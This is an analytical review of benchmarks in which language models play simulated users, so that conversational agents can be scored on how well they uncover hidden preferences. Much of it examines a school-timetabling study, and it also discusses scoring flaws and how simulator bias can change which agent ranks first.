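A single call to a language model both judges the match and writes the reply, so no separate program enforces the rules. If the model misses a match, its deflection is false. For example, an agent that asks about seating may be told "I don't have particular preferences" and reasonably drop the subject, even though the user wants a private room.

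A simulated user that overlooks answers in its own profile can lower an agent's score. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025), the simulated user looks up answers in a written profile of its film tastes and says "I don't know" if it finds none. When an off-the-shelf Gemini model played this user, it left more questions unanswered than a much smaller model trained for the role, and the same questioning agent reconstructed the profile less accurately.

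Even with perfect matching, the VagueBench user doesn't converse like a real person. It answers "Any requirements for your meal?" with only the occasion, whereas a real diner might well mention the budget and the private room too. This favours agents that work through a checklist. But the user also never gives half an answer, changes the subject or refuses to elaborate. Zhang and colleagues say the gains they measured are therefore likely an upper bound.

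The prompt in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) makes the simulated user much less forthcoming. When the agent asks about preferences, the user gives answers like "whatever", because the agent is supposed to infer the preferences from memory. The user also accepts any recommendation that meets the explicit conditions of the request, so acceptance doesn't show whether the agent got the hidden preferences right.

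VagueBench uses a list of hidden items rather than a utility function. It counts the items recovered per question and checks the final answer against the full list, penalizing omissions and unsupported assumptions. The list can't resolve trade-offs. For example, if no restaurant offers a private room for $120, the list doesn't show whether the user would rather pay more or sit in the main room.

The VagueBench user also knows everything they want and only needs the right question. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, drop this assumption in a shopping test called CoShop. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, and can't answer a question about it. The simulated shopper has a target item, but at first has preferences about only a few of its features (about 4 of 37, on average, for clothes). What the agent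 does determines which others are added:

- A question is enough for features that the shopper can already judge, such as price.
- Examples are needed for features that the shopper recognises on sight.
- An explanation is needed for features that require technical knowledge.

After at most five turns of conversation, the agent recommends five items and the shopper picks one, judging only by the features added so far. Saracay and colleagues checked the idea with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Examples then led to a stated preference 85% of the time, and explanations 75%. The simulated shopper is easier to help than a real one, since the right kind of help always works at once and the shopper never forgets or reconsiders. The agent also earns credit only if the shopper picks the target, so an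 almost identical sweater counts as a failure.

*AcCoRD* sets a different rule for each of four kinds of preference. One of its shoppers, who is lactose intolerant, is looking for a protein powder:

| Kind of preference | Example | When the shopper reveals it | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | Dairy-free | When the agent asks | 1 if met, otherwise 0 |
| Soft | No genetically modified ingredients | When the agent asks, but admits flexibility only if the agent reports difficulty | 1 if met, otherwise 0.4 |
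| Unachievable | Strawberry, or else vanilla | Offers vanilla only after hearing that strawberry is unavailable | 1 for vanilla |
| Triggered | 19 servings | Only when the agent mentions that size | 1 if met, otherwise 0 |

Triggered preferences represent wishes that people form only when they see an option. Here they produce a shopper who deflects a general question about pack size but turns out to want exactly 19 servings once the agent names that number.

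A second model call checks each draft reply against the instructions and the conversation so far. If it finds an inconsistency, it returns an explanation and the simulator tries again, up to five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the simulated users' messages on eight tests. GPT-5.1, the model chosen to simulate users, passed every applicable test on 94.4% of its messages in the shopping task and 83.0% in the travel task. It did worst at revealing a triggered preference after the agent had mentioned it, with pass rates of 78.2% in shopping and 75.0% in travel.

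These lapses affect the agents' results, but probably not by much. Agents in the shopping task earned only 0.09 to 0.30 on triggered preferences. A simulator that responds correctly more than three-quarters of the time can't account for most of that shortfall. More likely, the agents seldom mentioned the right value.

The *AcCoRD* score is the average credit over all preferences, so it is a utility function with equal weights. The shopper looking for protein powder has six preferences, including gluten-free and a $45 budget. A powder that contains milk but meets the other five scores 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83. A dairy-free powder with genetically modified ingredients and the wrong pack size scores 4.4 ÷ 6 = 0.73, so the powder that could make the shopper ill scores higher. Both fail a stricter measure, which counts only outcomes that satisfy every preference. In the shopping task, a language model judges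 whether the product meets each preference, so the score still depends on the grader that a computed utility was meant to replace.

### Preferences shown only through behaviour

In *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the hidden preferences concern how a user likes to work with an agent. One user wants to confirm every action, another wants to confirm actions in groups, and a third wants no interruptions. There are 31 such preferences, covering 14 aspects of the interaction. GPT-4.1 plays a user with one of these preferences and must never state it outright. For example, the user who dislikes interruptions becomes impatient when the agent asks for confirmation.

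This depends heavily on how well the model plays the user, and the instructions don't always help. Users who want all the agent's questions at once and users who want them one at a time receive exactly the same instruction for making requests. Only their descriptions and sample reactions differ, so an agent may have to annoy the user before it can tell which kind of user it has. The same is true of users who want the agent to act on its own initiative and users who want it to wait for permission. For these two settings, the graders even receive the same reference sequence of actions.

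The four language models tested as agents also grade each conversation on scales from 1 to 5, and the outcome isn't assigned a utility. Li and colleagues had five volunteers rate 20 conversations, and the correlations with the models' ratings ranged from 0.52 to 0.78 across the scales. These correlations give some support to the models' ratings, but they don't show that the simulated users' reactions expressed the settings they were given.

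The same research group checked this in a later test, MemPABench (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Why Bother Me Again?*). They based four users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, changing names and places so that agents couldn't recognise them. Fixed rules and a language model block any message that names a setting. Two annotators read a sample of the conversations and found that the users' reactions conveyed the intended preference 99.3% of the time.

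At each decision point, the agent has to declare which setting it has chosen, and software carries out that choice. Scoring can then check whether the choice matches the user's setting, without a grader. This setup is less natural than ordinary use, where an assistant never has to state what it thinks the user wants.

MemPABench also changes five of each user's preference settings over a four-month story, after scripted events such as an action by the agent that has an unwanted consequence. The researchers know the correct setting before and after each event, so they can still score the test. But a match counts the same for every setting, even though an unnecessary question may waste only a few seconds of the user's time, while a message sent to their family without permission could do much more harm.

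## What the school-scheduling conversations showed

Rules and formulas like these leave a simulated user little room for error, but GPT-4.1 had much more when it played parents and principals in the school-scheduling study. Drossman and colleagues ran most of the 3,488 conversations in the summer of 2025, with GPT-4.1 as both the simulated user and the agent. They tested eight agents. Four were different designs built on GPT-4.1, and the other four were the best and worst of those designs, each rebuilt on an older and a newer model.

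### One reply or a whole conversation

The best design uses four tools to adjust a solver's settings rather than writing code. The tools let it fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weights on the two district-wide figures, limit either figure, and remove a limit. The solver then finds the best timetable under those settings. Drossman and colleagues tested this agent in a single exchange and in a full conversation. They also ran a second version of the single exchange, in which the stakeholder was told that it had only one message and had to put everything into it.

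| Condition | Success, vague stakeholders | Success, precise stakeholders | Success, all | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening proposal only | – | – | 8.3% | 0.56 |
| One message, one reply | 15.6% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| One message with everything in it, one reply | 19.3% | 33.5% | 26.3% | 0.75 |
| Full conversation | 56.9% | 73.4% | 65.1% | 0.93 |

A single exchange did only about twice as well as leaving the timetable alone. A stakeholder who expects a conversation might hold things back in its first message, so the researchers added the version with everything in one message. Success rose only to 26.3%. They conclude that the remaining gap reflects "genuine preference discovery through conversation".

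Other explanations fit these numbers too. Precise stakeholders accounted for most of the gain from saying everything at once. The vague ones still had instructions to avoid numbers, so they couldn't say where their limits were, even if they wanted to.

Stakeholders are also not allowed to reveal their weights, which determine what to give up when wishes conflict. Suppose the Ortega parent had listed all three wishes, with exact limits, in one message. The agent would have found that no timetable meets them all and had to guess which one to drop. Dropping the early start gives a utility of 0.748, dropping the limit on average change gives 0.584, and dropping the limit on peak load gives 0.542. The parent would need a second message to say whether the guess was right, even if it had known its preferences perfectly from the start.

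Giving the agent a single number can greatly improve its timetable. In one published example, a stakeholder wants Muir, another pre-kindergarten, to start earlier. In the ordinary single exchange, it asks whether this is possible and how it would affect the district, and the agent's timetable scores 0.80. In the version with everything in one message, the stakeholder adds that it would love to keep the peak load under 2,050 students. The agent imposes that limit and finds the best possible timetable.

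### Four designs of agent

The other three designs write their own code. The simplest imitates a general-purpose chatbot and has only the information the stakeholder gives it. The second has a prompt that describes the district and the optimisation problem, but gets the solver's results as raw variables. The third has the same prompt but gets the results as a readable timetable. The table gives the success rate of each design with each version of the stakeholder.

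| Stakeholder | Tool agent | Code, readable results | Code, raw results | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague, yes/no feedback | 44.0% | 42.2% | 35.8% | 24.8% |
| Vague, detailed feedback | 69.7% | 56.0% | 52.3% | 37.6% |
| Precise, yes/no feedback | 70.6% | 53.2% | 49.5% | 32.1% |
| Precise, detailed feedback | 76.1% | 67.9% | 63.3% | 31.1% |
| All | 65.1% | 54.8% | 50.2% | 31.4% |
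| Average length in turns | 6.52 | 6.10 | 6.31 | 8.84 |

Drossman and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the designs differ. The chatbot often tried timetables one by one instead of formulating an optimisation problem. This works tolerably with 59,049 timetables but would be hopeless for a whole district.

The agent with raw results sometimes misread the solver's variables and presented a timetable that the solver had never produced. Any assignment of the three times to the ten schools is a valid timetable, so the utility-check tool would score the invented one like any other, and a misreading could count as a success by chance.

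Agents that write code can also violate the problem's rules without anyone noticing. In one conversation, the principal of Everett, a middle school, asks for a later start and a lower peak. The agent offers, among other things, to let some schools go without a start time. The principal agrees, and the agent's code then exempts McCoppin, a pre-kindergarten, from the rule that every school must have one. The tool agent can't make this mistake because none of its tools can change that rule. When the same principal wants to keep Everett at 9:30 with less disruption elsewhere, the tool agent correctly answers that the average change can't go below 16 minutes (the minimum is 16.5) and suggests which constraints to relax.

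The comparison across model generations is mostly of historical interest, since all three models are now old. The tool agent succeeded with 34.4% of stakeholders on GPT-3.5-turbo, 65.1% on GPT-4.1 and 63.3% on GPT-5. The chatbot succeeded with 11.0%, 31.4% and 44.7%, respectively. The chatbot was catching up, while the tool agent had stopped improving, even though it called the solver 13.35 times per conversation on GPT-5, up from 6.23.

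Drossman and colleagues note that they developed the tool agent's prompt and tools for GPT-4.1. The stakeholder may also be part of the reason, since it apparently stayed on GPT-4.1 throughout and tends to give up after six or seven messages, which limits what any agent can achieve.

### How far the stakeholder's settings move the score

With the tool agent and vague stakeholders, switching from yes/no to detailed feedback raised success from 44.0% to 69.7%, a gain of 25.7 percentage points with no change to the agent. Giving the agent tools instead of code, which was the purpose of the design work, raised success by 10.3 points. Changing both stakeholder settings raised the tool agent's success from 44.0% to 76.1%, a gain almost as large as the 33.7-point difference between the chatbot and the tool agent.

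The stakeholder's prompt already contains nearly everything that detailed feedback adds, so most of the 25.7 points probably come from things GPT-4.1 could have worked out from the prompt. GPT-4.1's failure to do so lowered the tested agent's score.

For precise stakeholders, the same switch made a difference of only 5.5 points. A likely reason is that a precise stakeholder can state its limit once and the agent can impose it. With every new proposal, a vague stakeholder has to notice which wish is still unmet and then hint at it.

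The four designs rank in the same order in each of the four groups of stakeholders, which is good evidence that the order isn't an accident of one setting. The gaps between them are much less stable. With vague stakeholders and yes/no feedback, the tool agent succeeded with 48 of 109 and the best code agent with 46. With precise stakeholders and the same feedback, the counts were 77 and 58. A laboratory that tested with only the first group would have concluded that the tools were barely worth building.

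Comparing scores between studies is even riskier. The code agent with readable results scores 67.9% with the easiest stakeholders, while the tool agent scores 44.0% with the hardest. Someone who saw only those two figures would wrongly pick the code agent.

### The Ortega parent's eight messages

Drossman and colleagues print in full one conversation that they call typical of a high-quality interaction. In it, the tool agent talks to the Ortega parent, who is vague and gets detailed feedback. The parent needs eight messages to reach its maximum utility. The table lists the timetables the parent saw, in order, and how each one scored on Ortega's start time, the average change (limit 11.5 minutes) and the peak load (limit 2,500 students).

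| What the parent had asked for | Timetable it saw | Start + change + peak | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet (opening proposal) | Ortega 9:30, 8.5 min, 2,565 students | 0 + 0.416 + 0 | 0.416 |
| The earliest slot | Ortega 7:50, 19.5 min, 2,453 students | 0.252 + 0 + 0.332 | 0.584 |
| The middle slot, to spare other schools | Ortega 8:40, 11.5 min, 2,565 students | 0.126 + 0.416 + 0 | 0.542 |
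| A lower peak, with a little more change | Ortega 8:40, 14.5 min, 2,560 students | 0.126 + 0 + 0 | 0.126 |
| Less change and a lower peak together | Ortega 9:30, 11.5 min, 2,453 students | 0 + 0.416 + 0.332 | 0.748 |

The parent's first message is entirely about getting Ortega an earlier start. By the parent's own table, the best single change to the opening proposal would have been to bring the peak under 2,500, which adds 0.332. The earliest possible start adds only 0.252.

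The agent asks which slot the parent would like, and the parent picks 7:50. The resulting timetable also happens to fix the peak, because the solver has swapped Balboa and Galileo. The parent is pleased with the start time but finds the average change "kinda high". The agent correctly explains that a 7:50 start rules out an average below 12 minutes, and suggests 8:40.

The parent accepts the suggestion, and its utility falls from 0.584 to 0.542. It gains 0.416 by meeting the limit on average change but loses 0.332 on the peak and 0.126 on the start time. Yet it replies as if the schedule had improved. It says that the average shift is looking "quite a bit better", that it appreciates the earlier slot, and that only the number of students who start at once is "nagging" at it.

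Each of these remarks is defensible by itself, since the average change has come down. But the previous timetable had no problem with the peak, and nothing in the message suggests that the parent preferred it. An agent that inferred preferences from the parent's reactions would rank the two timetables in the wrong order.

The paper's caption for the conversation swaps the two larger weights, giving 0.42 to the peak and 0.33 to the average change. With those weights, the parent's utility falls even further at this step, from 0.668 to 0.458.

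The parent then asks for a lower peak and offers to accept a little more change at other schools in return. The agent presents two options, which cap the average change at 16 and 20 minutes, but both give the same timetable, the worst of the conversation. It moves the Transition Training Center, which has five students who rely on district transport, so the peak drops by five students and the average change rises to 14.5 minutes. The timetable now misses both of the parent's limits. The parent's utility has dropped by 0.416, but it sounds about as mildly dissatisfied as before.

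The agent also wrongly tells the parent that a cap of 20 minutes leaves no room for a lower peak. The opening proposal with Ortega and Galileo at 8:40, Balboa at 7:50 and Lick at 9:30 has an average change of 19.5 minutes and a peak load of 2,386. This timetable would have been worth only 0.458 to the Ortega parent, so the error did no harm here. A stakeholder who put more weight on the peak might have given up an attainable wish because of it. The parent can't catch the mistake, and the conversation's score of 1 doesn't reflect it.

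In its seventh message, the parent finally asks the agent to lower both district-wide figures together, "even if Ortega wasn't quite at 7:50". The agent moves Ortega back to 9:30, swaps Balboa and Galileo again, and reaches the best timetable. The parent is delighted but notes that Ortega starts later than it had hoped.

### Discovery, or a misleading description

Drossman and colleagues see preference discovery at work. None of the parent's requests, taken alone, points to the best timetable. The agent shows what each request would cost the rest of the district, and in this way the parent comes to see that a late start suits it best after all. They add that a person may recognise the merits of the original proposal only after exploring the alternatives nearby. (In this case the final timetable isn't quite the original proposal. Balboa and Galileo have traded slots, which raises the parent's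 utility from 0.416 to 0.748.)

The wording of the parent's prompt may be a simpler explanation. The character description opens with the wish for Ortega to start "as early as possible", which makes the start time seem like the parent's main concern, but the utility table gives it the smallest of the three weights. GPT-4.1 received both the description and the table, and for most of the conversation its replies matched the description.

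On this reading, the simulated parent did not discover its preferences during the conversation, because the prompt had fully specified them from the start. The conversation was long because the agent first had to work through requests that came from the parent's description but added little to its utility. The description also allows for a later start, though, so the ending is consistent with it.

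An experiment that Drossman and colleagues didn't run could separate the two explanations. The description would lead with the two limits and mention the early start last, and the utility function would stay the same. If the parent is learning about trade-offs, this change should make little difference, because the parent would still have to find out what is possible. If the original description is misleading, the conversation should get much shorter.

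An easier check is to use the released conversations to see whether stakeholders whose own school has the smallest weight take longer or fail more often than the others. This would be weaker evidence, because those stakeholders' wishes may also be harder to satisfy for other reasons.

Which explanation is right matters a lot for the claim that the conversations show people finding out what they want, but it may not matter for ranking the agents. Many real parents would start with their own child's school and turn out to care more about something else, and an agent has to cope with them whatever the cause.

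The simulated shopper in Saracay and colleagues' study did have something to find out, since it starts with only a few preferences and forms others during the conversation. Their study also has a condition that the school study lacks, in which the agent receives the full preferences at the start. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target item 94.3% of the time in that condition, but when it had to rely on five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the target 27.6% of the time. So the agent was good at searching, and the lower rate came from how little the conversation helped the shopper.

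No one knows how well the tool agent would have done if it had seen the stakeholder's whole utility table, so it is unclear how many of its failures came from misunderstanding the stakeholder and how many from using its tools badly.

### Stakeholders who left early or slipped out of their role

The tool agent brought 284 of the 436 stakeholders to their maximum utility. The rest, about a third, ended the conversation before reaching it because they were satisfied with less or saw no way forward. (Drossman and colleagues count 153 of these, but the totals leave 152.) None of them reached the limit of 20 messages. With the best code agent, 239 reached the maximum, 194 left early, and 3 ran out of messages.

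Since the published prompt forbids this, GPT-4.1 also broke a rule every time the tool agent failed. The average conversation lasted 6.5 turns, leaving most of the permitted messages unused. Some of the abandoned conversations would surely have succeeded if the stakeholder had carried on, but the published figures don't show how many.

The stakeholders who left were doing fairly well when they gave up. An average score of 0.93 with a success rate of 65.1% implies that the unsuccessful conversations averaged about 0.80, well above the opening proposal's 0.56. Giving up at that point is humanlike, but nobody chose that point or has compared it with the behaviour of real parents. It resulted from how GPT-4.1 interpreted a prompt that told it not to give up.

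The stakeholder who wanted an earlier start for Muir departs from its description in a different way. Drossman and colleagues describe it as a transportation coordinator, but in its messages it refers to "our current start time" and "our students, families, and teachers", as if it worked at the school, and it mentions transport only as one consequence among others. The paper also labels these messages "Everett Principal", which is a different role at a different school.

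The label is most likely a slip in preparing the paper. The voice is harder to explain that way, though the description may also contain a slip. The design makes this problem more likely, because every stakeholder has a wish about one particular school and gets its role at random. A coordinator responsible for a whole district has no obvious reason to want one pre-kindergarten to open earlier, so GPT-4.1 may have put the character in a position where the wish made sense.

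None of this affects the score, because the utility function doesn't include the role. But it does weaken the argument for having roles, which is that the agent must learn to interpret how different people talk.

### An agent that ignores the words

All four agents the study compares try to understand the stakeholder. A control agent that didn't try would show how much of the score is available without any understanding.

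This could be a lot, because the results count the best timetable shown at any point, and each stakeholder's best timetable is one of roughly 20 efficient ones for its school. An agent could note the school's name in the first message, read nothing after that, and show those 20 timetables in a fixed order, two or three to a message. It would show every stakeholder its best timetable well within the limit of 20 messages. If the stakeholders checked every timetable and didn't walk out, its success rate would be close to 100%, compared with 65.1% for the tool agent.

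More attempts alone could account for part of the rise in success from 16.7% with one exchange to 65.1% with a conversation. If each of the 20 timetables is equally likely to be the best one, a single proposal from the list has a 5% chance of being right. The tool agent called the solver 6.23 times per conversation on average. An agent that showed six different timetables from the list would succeed 30% of the time without learning any of the stakeholder's preferences. These figures are rough, because some of the tool agent's solver calls returned nothing new and its proposals didn't have to be on the list.

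Vague and precise stakeholders with yes/no feedback have the same utility functions and differ only in how they talk. Using the same tool for both groups, the tool agent succeeded with 44.0% of the vague stakeholders and 70.6% of the precise ones. An agent that ignored the words would have done about equally well with both groups, unless one gave up sooner. So what the stakeholders said contributed to the agent's success, and the control would show how much.

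*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) shows how much less impressive a result can look when compared with a control. Language models play a seller who negotiates the price of a package of car options with simulated buyers over at most five rounds. Formulas set how much each buyer will pay and when the buyer walks away, and the seller sees only coarse facts such as age and income bands. Across 7,500 negotiations, the models closed more than 99% of their deals.

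The best language model seller made an average profit of $6,749. A seller that acted at random made $6,572, and one that followed a simple rule for lowering its price step by step made $14,774. Lei warns against concluding that language models are bad at pricing in general. Only the comparison with the other two sellers revealed that profits were hardly better than chance despite a deal rate above 99%.

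Test designers can also make lucky guesses less likely. The travel task in *AcCoRD* has one right option for each booking. For every wish that can't be met, the designers add a decoy that satisfies all the traveller's other preferences but fails the compromise the traveller would accept, so an agent that never asks about the compromise can't find the right option "through coincidence". In the school task, an agent can find the right timetable by chance, and the stakeholder will tell it when it has.

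A more radical solution is to give no credit for the outcome. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites the school study as evidence that interaction helps, but says that in such work the effectiveness of interaction "is not isolated as an explicit evaluation target". Its benchmark has 100 descriptions of optimisation problems with 178 facts removed, such as whether a delivery van has to return to the depot. The simulated user answers only what the agent asks. The agent gets credit for a fact only if it asked about it, or openly checked an assumption about it, before declaring itself ready to build the model. Silent assumptions are recorded separately and get no credit, even when they are correct.

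The drawback is that a judge has to decide whether a question was close enough to the missing fact, and the utility function was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary. Adding the control would be simpler for school timetables, because the solver, the stakeholders and the scoring already exist. At 23 cents a conversation, another 436 would cost about $100.

### One small district and no people

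Drossman and colleagues studied a single decision problem with ten schools. They expect well-designed tools to have a larger advantage on larger problems. This is plausible because the chatbot tries timetables one by one, but they haven't tested it. They also expect better language models to play more faithful stakeholders. The study has no evidence on that either, because it compared model generations only as tested agents.

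GPT-4.1 played every stakeholder, so the results can't show whether a real parent would be as polite about a worse timetable as the Ortega parent was, or would leave after six messages. The tool agent's lead over the chatbot in all four groups of simulated stakeholders is encouraging, but it might not hold with real parents.

The real project in San Francisco differed in size and also in its need for consensus. An earlier attempt to optimise school hours in Boston had failed because the people affected felt excluded. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* therefore treats choosing a timetable as a policy problem, in which officials need time and knowledge to reach a consensus. The researchers gave them interactive spreadsheets to explore the options. INFORMS reports that a majority of the elementary school families and staff who responded to a survey afterwards approved of the changes,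 though not every family could have its favourite start time.

In each conversation, the district's timetable has to suit only one simulated stakeholder, so the stakeholders never have to agree with one another. A real district can adopt only one timetable, but the success rate of 65.1% means that 284 stakeholders each saw the timetable that suited them best, and those timetables differed widely.

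## What theory says about when a simulated user gives a fair test

No language model plays a parent perfectly, so every test with simulated parents contains some error. Some errors shift all agents' scores by the same amount, while others make a good agent look no better than a bad one. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) uses probability theory to identify which instructions to a simulated user cause the second, harmful kind.

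Their analysis centres on the control variable z, which is whatever the tester specifies about the user. It can be a trait such as low patience, a goal, or an outcome such as "ends up frustrated". A hidden utility function is also a control variable.

### The probability of a conversation

A conversation alternates between user turns (u) and agent turns (a). Let h be everything said before the current user turn. The agent replies with probability π(a | h, u), which depends only on what it has read. The simulator produces the user's next message with probability P_sim(u | h, z).

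To compare simulation with reality, take any complete conversation with this agent. Divide its probability among real users with property z by its probability in the simulation. The result is a product over all the turns:

W(z) = ∏ [P(u | h, z) ÷ P_sim(u | h, z)] × ∏ [P(a | h, u, z) ÷ π(a | h, u)]

If W is 1 for every possible conversation, the simulation is perfect. The left-hand product, the user term, measures errors in the user's messages. It falls below 1 when the simulator produces messages more often than real users of this kind would send them.

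The right-hand product, the agent term, is more surprising, because the same agent takes part in the real and the simulated conversations. Its numerator includes only the real conversations that have property z, so if z is an outcome, this selection changes the mix of replies. For example, bad replies are more common in conversations that ended in frustration than in conversations generally, even though the agent couldn't know how they would end.

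Now suppose the tester fixes z before the conversation and the agent can't see it. Given h and u, knowing z doesn't help predict the agent's reply, so the numerator equals the denominator at every turn and the agent term is exactly 1.

### Three agents with the same score

Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example. A user makes a vague request, the agent recommends item 0 or item 1, and the user buys it or leaves. Item 1 leads to a purchase 80% of the time and item 0 20% of the time. An old agent recommended each item equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase.

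Of those purchases, 80% followed a recommendation of item 1 (0.4 ÷ 0.5). With z = "makes a purchase", the agent term for item 1 is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. With z = "arrived in a hurry", it would be 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, because the old agent chose at random whether or not the user was in a hurry.

Many researchers build simulators from logs like these. A language model reads each finished conversation and labels it, and the simulator then learns to produce the user's messages from the label. In this example, it learns that users labeled "purchase" buy whatever the agent shows them. Half of the logged conversations have that label, so half of the simulated users buy.

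| Agent | True purchase rate | Simulated purchase rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always recommends item 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Old agent, chooses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always recommends item 1 | 80% | 50% |

Tennenholtz and colleagues give the last row as their example, and the first follows by the same reasoning. The simulator can't be used to distinguish the best possible agent from the worst. It matches the old agent's real purchase rate, but even with that agent, half of the simulated purchases follow item 0, compared with a fifth of the real ones.

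They call this look-ahead bias, because the label carries information from the end of the conversation back into earlier turns. Their first theorem shows that, at each turn, the simulation misstates the conversation's probability by a factor equal to the label's probability just before the agent's reply divided by its probability just after. The factor is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 for a purchase after item 1, and 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 for a user who leaves after seeing item 1. These probabilities come from the old agent's logs, so nothing about the new agent can reduce the bias.

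The effect also appeared with four shoe-shopping assistants that were not part of the simulator's training. The researchers asked the simulator for users who end up frustrated and ran 500 conversations with each assistant. Between 75% and 78% of the users became frustrated, whether the assistant was warm and attentive or lectured them drily about materials.

The researchers then replaced the outcome with a starting mood and a rule for how the user loses patience, for instance after repeated misunderstandings. With a low-patience rule, 9.8% of users became frustrated with the warm assistant and 38.6% with the lecturing one. This version can show which assistant handles impatient people better, but the study's human data can't confirm the exact rates because they cover shoppers in general.

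### The effect of conversation length

A tester who knows a simulator is biased might try to correct for it by giving more weight to conversations the simulator produces too rarely. To correct for errors in the user's messages, the right weight is the user term in W. These weights average 1, but if they vary a lot, a few conversations dominate the result.

A second theorem shows that the variance of the weights can grow geometrically with the length of the conversation. Suppose that at every turn, given the conversation so far, the ratio for the user's message has a variance of at least η > 0. Then after T turns, the variance of the weights is at least (1 + η)^T − 1.

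In the paper's worked example, half of the users open with request A and half with request B. The old agent satisfies 100% of the A users and 50% of the B users, while a stricter new agent satisfies 50% and 10%. A simulator trained on the old agent's satisfied users opens with A two-thirds of the time, but A users would make up five-sixths of the new agent's satisfied users. The ratio of the new share to the old is 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B. Weighted by how often the simulator opens with each request, these ratios have a variance of 0.125.

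If every turn were this volatile, the variance of the weights would be at least 1.03 after 6 turns and 9.5 after 20. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of conversations by 1 plus this variance. By that rule, 1,000 conversations of 20 turns would have an effective sample size of at most about 95.

The theorem is about the weights, not the raw score, so a tester who just averages the simulated scores may get a stable but wrong number.

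Its condition also matters more than the paper suggests. Testing a new agent doesn't always produce a variance above zero, although Tennenholtz and colleagues write that it does. If the new agent had halved both success rates, to 50% and 25%, its satisfied users would still have opened with A two-thirds of the time, so both ratios would be 1 and the variance would be 0. The problem at this step arises only when the new agent changes the mix of requests that lead to the outcome.

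The condition seems to hold in the shoe-shopping data. The researchers estimated the weights with two classifiers, one trained on conversations with the old assistants and the other on conversations with the new ones. For the standard simulator, their variance rose from 0.24 after two turns to 5.14 after five. For a simulator that updated the user's mood at each turn and knew the assistant's instructions, it was only 0.05 after five turns. The comparison somewhat favors this second simulator, because the researchers calculated its weights relative to the changing moods instead of a final label.

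### Which hidden utilities pass

Drossman and colleagues fixed every stakeholder's utility function before any conversation. The Ortega parent values a small average change at 0.416 however good or bad the agent is. The agent term is therefore 1, and the hidden utility causes no look-ahead bias.

A tester can check an instruction to a simulated user by asking whether a real person could have had the property it describes before meeting the agent. "Won't settle for less than the best timetable" passes, because it describes a demanding person whom a good agent can still satisfy. "End up dissatisfied" fails, even though the tester also writes it before the conversation starts. Real people become dissatisfied partly because of what the agent does, so this instruction decides in advance something the test is supposed to measure.

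A simulated user whose preferences change during the conversation can also give a fair test, if the rule for changing them is fixed in advance and depends only on what has happened so far. The simulated shopper in Saracay and colleagues' study, who forms a preference after seeing examples, meets this condition. Ann would also meet it if she stopped minding a late landing once the agent explained that the airport has a night train.

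Preferences taken from old conversations are riskier. Zhou and colleagues describe a real user who wanted a voice assistant with speech models that run on an ordinary processor. The agent suggested two models, and the profile extracted from the conversation listed both as the user's requirements. A new agent that chose equally good alternatives would seem to ignore the user's wishes.

In an experiment, they also rewrote profiles to make dissatisfaction with the original agent a permanent trait. Agreement with a reference ranking of agents fell by an average of 0.06 on Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. This drop was modest, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of nine agents, the number in their main comparison of simulators, changes tau by 0.056.

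Fixing the utility in advance does not reduce the user term. When GPT-4.1, playing the user, leaves early, reveals a weight or sounds pleased with a worse timetable, the error is in the user's messages and can occur with any utility function. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that their patience rules avoid look-ahead bias, but the proof assumes that the simulator otherwise behaves exactly like the users it learned from.

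### When the ranking survives

Many tests only need to show which of two agents is better. Let S be an agent's success rate with real users, and let b be the amount that the simulator adds to it. For agents A and B:

simulated difference = (S_A − S_B) + (b_A − b_B)

If the simulated user's bias is the same for both agents, it cancels, and the difference between their scores is right even if both scores are far too high. If the bias differs, a truly better agent A still ranks first as long as the difference in bias, b_B − b_A, is smaller than the difference in true scores, S_A − S_B.

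*AutoSim* (2026), a search-engine study, came close to the harmless case. It reports that search systems ranked the same whichever simulator wrote the queries, although a wordy simulator overstated search quality by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is less likely to hold for conversational agents, because they differ in how much they depend on the user. Suppose a thorough agent asks a traveller five questions and finds the best flight only if all five answers are accurate. A quick agent asks two questions and, if both answers are accurate, finds the best flight 80% of the time. Otherwise it fails. Real travellers give an accurate answer 90% of the time, and simulated ones 98%.

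| | Thorough agent | Quick agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success with real travellers | 0.9⁵ = 59.0% | 0.8 × 0.9² = 64.8% |
| Success with simulated travellers | 0.98⁵ = 90.4% | 0.8 × 0.98² = 76.8% |
| Bias | 31.4 points | 12.0 points |

The quick agent is 5.8 points better with real travellers, but the thorough agent is 13.6 points better in the simulation. The simulated travellers are 8 points too accurate on every answer with both agents, and the thorough agent benefits more because it relies on more answers. Since simulators tend to be more cooperative than people, other simulated tests may well favour thorough agents too.

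In the school study, such effects differed widely between agents. With yes/no feedback, switching from vague to precise stakeholders raised the success rate by 26.6 percentage points for the tool agent, 11.0 for the best code agent and 7.3 for the chatbot. If the parents simulated by GPT-4.1 express themselves more clearly than real parents, the study probably exaggerates the tool agent's lead. Among vague stakeholders, the tool agent led the best code agent only narrowly, and real parents who are somewhat vaguer still could plausibly reverse that lead.

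Such biases are hard to spot in the conversations. Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and praise it more warmly, which lowered ranking agreement by 0.04. They tried four earlier sets of simulator checks, and none detected the change. Two people who compared the altered conversations with normal ones picked out the altered one 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

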